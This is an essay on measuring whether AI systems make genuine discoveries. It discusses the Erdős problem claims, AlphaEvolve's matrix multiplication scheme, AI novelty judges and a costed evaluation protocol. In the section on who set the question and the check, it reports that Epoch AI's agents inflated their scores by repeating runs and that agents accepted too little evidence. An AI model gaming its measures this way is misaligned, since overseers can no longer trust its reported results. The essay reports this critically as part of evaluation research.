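Some uses of coding agents in research need no original idea, such as rerunning a published study from its code and data and comparing the results with those in the paper. Kirgis and colleagues cite other work by members of their group in which agents did this far better than agents of two years earlier. In their own failed projects, too, the agents got complicated research code to run, but they used it on the wrong experiments.

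Finding an unknown flaw in existing software is closer to discovery, because nobody has reported the flaw before and the software's maintainers can usually confirm it. For example, one researcher's AI-assisted reports to curl led to roughly 50 fixes, and Claude found hundreds of bugs while proving the security of open-source libraries.

Such counts don't show how much AI has added, because other tools or people might have found many of the same flaws with similar effort. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026) reviews the public evidence on this question for Claude Mythos Preview, a model to which Anthropic restricted access in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. Epoch AI concluded that the model's ability to exploit flaws had really jumped, to about seven months ahead of the trend, but that the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

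### Who set the question, the measure and the check

The cases differ in how much of the research people did before and after the agents' work.

| Case | Who chose the question | Measure of success | Who or what checked the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two unpublished questions | The original papers' authors | A paper good enough for NeurIPS | The original papers' authors |
| New training method | Epoch AI | Gain over an existing method | Epoch AI's researchers |
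| Ten faults in small models | People who had already described the faults | A score for each fault | Those scores |
| 936 studies | Agents, within topics set by people | Mostly the agents' own choice | Other agents, and the preprint's researchers |
| Enzyme system | Anthropic's scientists, in broad terms | None fixed in advance, as far as is known | Anthropic, then outside biologists |
| Protein designs | OpenAI | Binding to a chosen target | Laboratory tests |
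| Software flaws | People, by choosing the software | Whether the flaw is real | The software's maintainers |

People chose the question or the general topic in every case, so the successes are not evidence that agents can recognise which questions matter. In the clearest successes, people also specified in advance how to measure the results. When agents had to decide for themselves what would count as a convincing result, they tended to accept too little evidence.

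Epoch AI's agents failed even with a clear measure, and they made their scores look better by repeating runs. Epoch AI's researchers noticed only because they examined what the agents had done. The binding test is harder to exploit this way, because a design that doesn't bind will usually fail again when someone repeats the experiment.

The enzyme case is different again because biologists dispute whether the pattern was new and how much it matters, and no experiment Claude could have run would have answered either question. They don't dispute that the pattern exists, and if Mestre is right, two groups found it, which makes it more likely to be real.

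## How to measure whether a result is new

A discovery has to be correct, previously unknown and valuable to experts, and each of these needs its own test. How much credit an AI system deserves depends on whether a simple method would have found the same result and on what people contributed. A result can be a real discovery even if a simple method would have found it or people did much of the work.

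Correctness is the only one of these questions that has an exact check, and it is the easiest to settle, provided that an exact evaluator or a proof checker covers the whole claim. The main risk is that the check covers a slightly different claim, as it did for the scheduler that skipped 99 jobs.

### Did anyone already know it?

In October 2025, Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten problems posed by Paul Erdős that were "listed as open" on erdosproblems.com, a website run by the mathematician Thomas Bloom. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then announced in a post he later deleted that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved problems. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", because GPT-5 had found published papers that already solved the problems. According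 to The Decoder, "open" on Bloom's site meant only that he personally knew of no solution.

Bloom said that GPT-5 had found references. Finding forgotten proofs is useful work, but it was a mistake to call it solving. Some critics overstated that mistake. Olson (2025), for example, wrote in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check* that the model had scraped answers off the internet and presented them as its own.

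Two months later, two young AI enthusiasts, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, made a similar mistake. On Christmas morning, Barreto posted a proof of Problem 333, which he believed was the first Erdős problem solved entirely by a language model. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that within hours another user pointed to a 1977 paper in which Erdős had settled the problem himself. Barreto, who said this was the second time this had happened to him, asked everyone on the site to search the literature more carefully.

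In January 2026, a team led by Google DeepMind reported on 700 problems that Bloom's site labelled open. With Gemini's help, the team solved four and found old solutions to nine more in the literature. A problem that somebody solved in passing decades ago is probably easier than one that nobody has solved, so already-solved problems will make up a disproportionate share of an AI system's successes.

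People now record these results more carefully. The mathematician Terence Tao started a public page that tracks what AI tools have contributed to Erdős problems and separates finding an existing solution from producing a new one. In the months after October 2025, AI helped move about 100 problems to "solved", mostly through literature search. The next claim by Barreto and Price was also checked more thoroughly. They used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve Problem 728 in early January. An AI tool called Aristotle confirmed the logic of the proof, and nobody could find an earlier proof.

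A literature search that finds nothing is only moderate evidence that a result is new. The earlier result may use different terms, appear as a remark in a paper about something else, or never have been published. Language models help with the first two problems. François Charton, an engineer at the company AxiomMath, told Physics World that the models have proven useful for finding similar problems and proofs in past literature. Anyone who announces an AI result can run such a search first, and should say how they searched.

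### Problems that were open on a fixed date

Another approach is to choose problems that had no published answer when the model's training data ended. Kirgis and colleagues did this with two unpublished papers. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a larger test with 68 Erdős problems, all open as of August 2026. Bloom chose them because he considered them important and difficult. The model must prove or disprove each statement in Lean, with no internet access and a budget of $300 per problem.

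A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and four other models solved none. Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts, often with a larger budget, and it solved three more. The successful attempts cost between $47 and $1,384 each, but all the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each problem solved. A developer who reported only the successful attempts would make the results look far cheaper than they were.

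Such a test goes out of date because later models may learn a solution in training once someone publishes it. When comparing models, Epoch AI therefore plans to leave out any problem solved before a model's training cutoff. The Lean requirement can also cause the test to miss a real discovery. OpenAI's proof about unit distances was 18 pages long, but the Lean version was 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to include a proof of a deep theorem that the paper could cite.

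### Simple methods and human help

Plain sampling and parameter tuning, the two baselines described earlier, test whether a simple method would have been enough. For a fair comparison, the simple method needs the same budget and the same information about the problem, and its model's training data must end before the result came out. Gideoni and colleagues met the training-data condition because the data for their Gemini 2.5 models ended in January 2025, a few months before Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve's results. If someone repeats the comparison in 2027 with a new model, that model may simply recall the published results. The best time to run the baselines is therefore before publication, and the people making the claim are best placed to do it.

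The baselines can mislead whether they fail or succeed. If they fail, a different simple method might still have worked. If they succeed, they may have had an advantage over the original search, because their users knew that a better result existed and roughly how good it was. AlphaEvolve's Nikodym sets improved greatly after a hint of this kind.

To judge what people contributed, outsiders need to know the prompts, the number of attempts, the problems on which the system failed, and who picked the final answer. Even small details of a prompt can matter. Barreto and Price found that GPT-5.2 made little progress if they told it that a problem was unsolved, so they led it to think the problem was easier. Price also had a fresh chat check each proposed solution, and repeated this until one seemed to work. He says he does not know enough mathematics to verify the final answers, so Barreto found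 mathematicians who could. An "autonomous" solution of this kind therefore involved several people, even if none supplied the central idea. Outsiders have to rely on honest reporting for these details, and companies have disclosed little about the experiments behind their best results.

### Does the result matter?

Experts can rate a result without knowing who or what produced it. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024) reports one such experiment, involving more than 100 researchers in language processing. On a ten-point scale, AI ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and human ideas 4.84, a gap of a little under half a standard deviation that is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the AI ideas came from extensive sampling, as the survey *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) notes, so the human ideas were compared with a selection from a much larger pool. The experts were also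 rating proposals rather than finished work, and an idea can seem novel because the rater has not read the paper it repeats, or because others tried it and it failed.

Later use by others is a more demanding test. Within days of OpenAI's result on unit distances, mathematicians used related techniques to solve other important problems. Four of them, including Bloom, disproved a version of a well-known conjecture about sums and products of numbers. This is much better evidence of value than a rating, because the result helped people do something they could not do before. But later use usually takes longer to measure, and people know who produced the result. A result from a famous company gets attention that the same result from an unknown mathematician might not.

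### Can an AI judge replace the experts?

Many researchers use language models instead of experts to rate novelty because expert time is expensive. The largest test of such judges is in a survey of scientists by Bao, Evans and colleagues. The researchers gave 26 language models the central question from each of many recent preprints, without the preprint's own hypothesis, and had the models propose hypotheses. The preprints' authors then rated how novel, feasible and likely to be true the proposals were, and how willing they would be to adopt them. A total of 6,749 scientists returned 25,139 sets of ratings.

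The three language models used as judges, all from 2025, agreed only weakly with the scientists. No correlation was higher than 0.35, so a judge's scores explained at most about 12% of the variation in the experts' ratings. The judges gave nearly every idea a similar score, slightly above the middle of the scale. Every existing automated method did about as well as chance at identifying which of two ideas a scientist had rated as more novel.

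A small model that the researchers trained on the ratings did better, choosing correctly in 69% of pairs in biology and 64% in social science. For comparison, they found that two reviewers of the same conference papers agree on which paper is better 61% of the time. That was a different task, so the trained model isn't necessarily a better judge than a person. The model may also have learned the scientists' biases. The scientists rated an idea as less novel the more it resembled their own hypothesis, so their ratings partly measured how much an idea differed from their own thinking rather than from the literature.

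A more recent panel of AI judges did about as well as the best of those three. In *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026), the panel's novelty ratings had a correlation of 0.39 with experts' ratings on 98 proposals. With so few proposals, the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.55. The paper also compares two automated measures of novelty, which had a correlation of 0.35 on single ideas but 0.79 on the average scores of 14 systems. Averaging reduces random errors, so AI judges may be better at comparing systems than at judging one result. Any bias the judges share, such as higher ratings for unfamiliar wording, would remain.

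*The Alien Space of Science* (2026) reports better results for an AI judge, which compared pairs of AI-written research reports and matched the majority of five human experts on 8 of 10 pairs. Random guessing would match at least 8 of 10 about one time in twenty. The judge also agreed with individual experts more often than they agreed with each other, but agreement between the experts was low.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety proposals experts preferred. The best model matched the experts' labels on 60% of 92 pairs, against an estimated 77% for humans. Guessing would score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time, so the best model was barely distinguishable from chance. Wang's *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (2026) reran the test in November and found that two newer models scored near chance and Astra scored below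 it. These models are far better than their predecessors at mathematics, so skill at solving problems evidently doesn't guarantee this kind of judgment. TASTE tests judgments of a proposal's overall quality, and novelty is only part of that.

For now, AI judges are more useful for finding earlier work and raising specific objections, which people can check, than for deciding whether a result is new.

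### AlphaEvolve's 48 multiplications

Multiplying two 4×4 matrices takes 64 multiplications by the schoolbook method and 7 × 7 = 49 by applying Strassen's algorithm twice. In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced a scheme from AlphaEvolve that takes 48 for matrices of complex numbers. In its paper's abstract, the company calls this the first improvement on Strassen's algorithm "in this setting" in 56 years.

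Anyone can check that the scheme is correct. Each of the 48 products multiplies a combination of entries from one matrix by a combination from the other, and fixed sums of these products give the 16 entries of the answer. The scheme is correct if and only if it satisfies 16³ = 4,096 equations, one for each way of choosing an entry from each of the two input matrices and the answer matrix. A computer can verify these equations exactly.

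Whether it was new is harder to say, because a method with only 46 multiplications has existed since 1970. Abraham Waksman published it as an improvement on an idea of Shmuel Winograd's. Take two neighbouring entries a₁ and a₂ from a row of the first matrix, and the matching entries b₁ and b₂ from a column of the second. The answer needs a₁b₁ + a₂b₂, and this sum appears in two products:

(a₁ + b₂)(a₂ + b₁) = (a₁a₂ + b₁b₂) + (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂)

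(a₁ − b₂)(a₂ − b₁) = (a₁a₂ + b₁b₂) − (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂)

Adding the two lines and halving the result gives the unwanted part, a₁a₂ + b₁b₂. The term a₁a₂ depends only on the row, and b₁b₂ only on the column, so it is enough to calculate their sum for the seven row-column combinations in the first row or first column. The other nine follow by addition and subtraction. That takes 16 products of the first kind and 7 of the second, or 23 in all. Each row has two pairs of entries, so the whole calculation takes twice that, or 46 products.

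Waksman's method works only if the entries commute, meaning that b₂a₂ equals a₂b₂. Complex numbers do, so AlphaEvolve's 48 multiplications were never a record for a single pair of 4×4 complex matrices. But when the entries are themselves blocks of a larger matrix, they generally don't commute, so Waksman's method fails while Strassen's and AlphaEvolve's still work. Google DeepMind's claim therefore holds only among methods that don't require the entries to commute, a condition that the phrase "in this setting" doesn't spell out.

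Even with that condition, the claim of priority is doubtful. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, note that Igor Kaporin had announced a similar result in a November 2024 journal article. Kaporin's scheme differs from AlphaEvolve's because it requires complex numbers, whereas Dumas and colleagues rewrote AlphaEvolve's without them. So AlphaEvolve's scheme seems to be new, but it was apparently not the first to use fewer than 49 multiplications. An earlier Google DeepMind AI system had reached 47 in 2022, though only for number systems in which 1 + 1 = 0.

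Kaporin used nonlinear least squares, a conventional numerical method, which suggests that such a scheme could have been found without a language model. Nobody appears to have tried plain sampling on this problem, and it was not among the nine problems that Gideoni and colleagues tested.

People and AlphaEvolve both contributed to the search. Google DeepMind (2025) supplied a minimal code skeleton. In 15 rounds of changes, AlphaEvolve designed much of the optimisation program that found the scheme, including its loss function and starting values. Gideoni and colleagues point out that the developers also sometimes added their own ideas to the code to help the search for matrix algorithms.

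Within about a month, Dumas and colleagues had used the result to find an equivalent scheme with only rational coefficients, which works in any number system where one can divide by 2. Their later paper, *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices* (Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2026), gives a version with smaller rounding errors.

The practical value is much less certain. The first rational version takes 363 operations, of which 48 are multiplications and most of the rest are additions. The schoolbook method takes only 112, with 64 multiplications and 48 additions. In the forum thread *New 4x4 algorithm found*, a programmer points out that modern processors add about as fast as they multiply, so using fewer multiplications could save time only where each one is very slow, as it is with large blocks. When the method is applied repeatedly to blocks, the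 work grows as n^2.792, compared with n^2.807 for Strassen's method. For matrices with a million rows, this saves about a fifth of the work if the constant factors are equal.

The scheme is therefore correct, probably new as a scheme, and useful to specialists, which is considerably less than the headline claim would lead a reader to believe.

### A protocol and what it would cost

An evaluator could test an AI system's programming on 100 software tasks and its ability to make discoveries by examining ten results that its developer says are new. The table gives rough costs, assuming $100 per hour of expert time and $10 per agent attempt at a task.

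| What to report | How to measure it | Work | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint pass rate | Hidden functional and security tests, three attempts per task | 300 attempts | $3,000 |
| Review | Two maintainers judge 100 AI patches mixed with 25 human ones | 125 hours | $12,500 |
| Later maintenance | Developers make 30 further changes, each to an AI and a human version | 150 hours | $15,000 |
| Correctness of results | Rerun the exact check and read what it covers | 20 hours | $2,000 |
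| Earlier work | Literature search by a model, then by an expert | 100 hours | $10,000 |
| Simple methods | Plain sampling and parameter tuning | $100 per result | $1,000 |
| Value | Five experts rate each result blind | 100 hours | $10,000 |
| Use by others | Look for follow-up work after a year | 20 hours | $2,000 |

The total is $55,500, about a quarter of what Epoch AI's attempts on the 68 Erdős problems cost. The maintenance figure allows two and a half hours per change, roughly what developers needed in the experiment by Borg and colleagues. The $100 for simple methods is enough only when attempts are cheap to score. If a result came from a large search, the simple methods need a matching budget. The table leaves out the cost of writing new tasks and hidden tests, which could exceed the total. Reusing old tasks is cheaper, but their answers may be in the models' training data.

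The developer has to supply the record of what people contributed, including every problem on which the system failed. Before anyone searches for earlier work, the developer should write down the exact claim with all its conditions. For AlphaEvolve's matrix multiplication scheme, the claim would have had to state that the matrix entries need not commute.

The scores for code and for novelty should stay separate, because a combined score would let a famous theorem make up for insecure software. With 100 tasks, a joint pass rate of 25% would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points, so the test could not tell apart two systems five points apart.

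A team with a tenth of this budget, about $5,000, could still measure the joint pass rate and search for earlier work on two of the results. These checks would cover two common errors: accepting working code that is insecure and announcing a solution that someone has already published.
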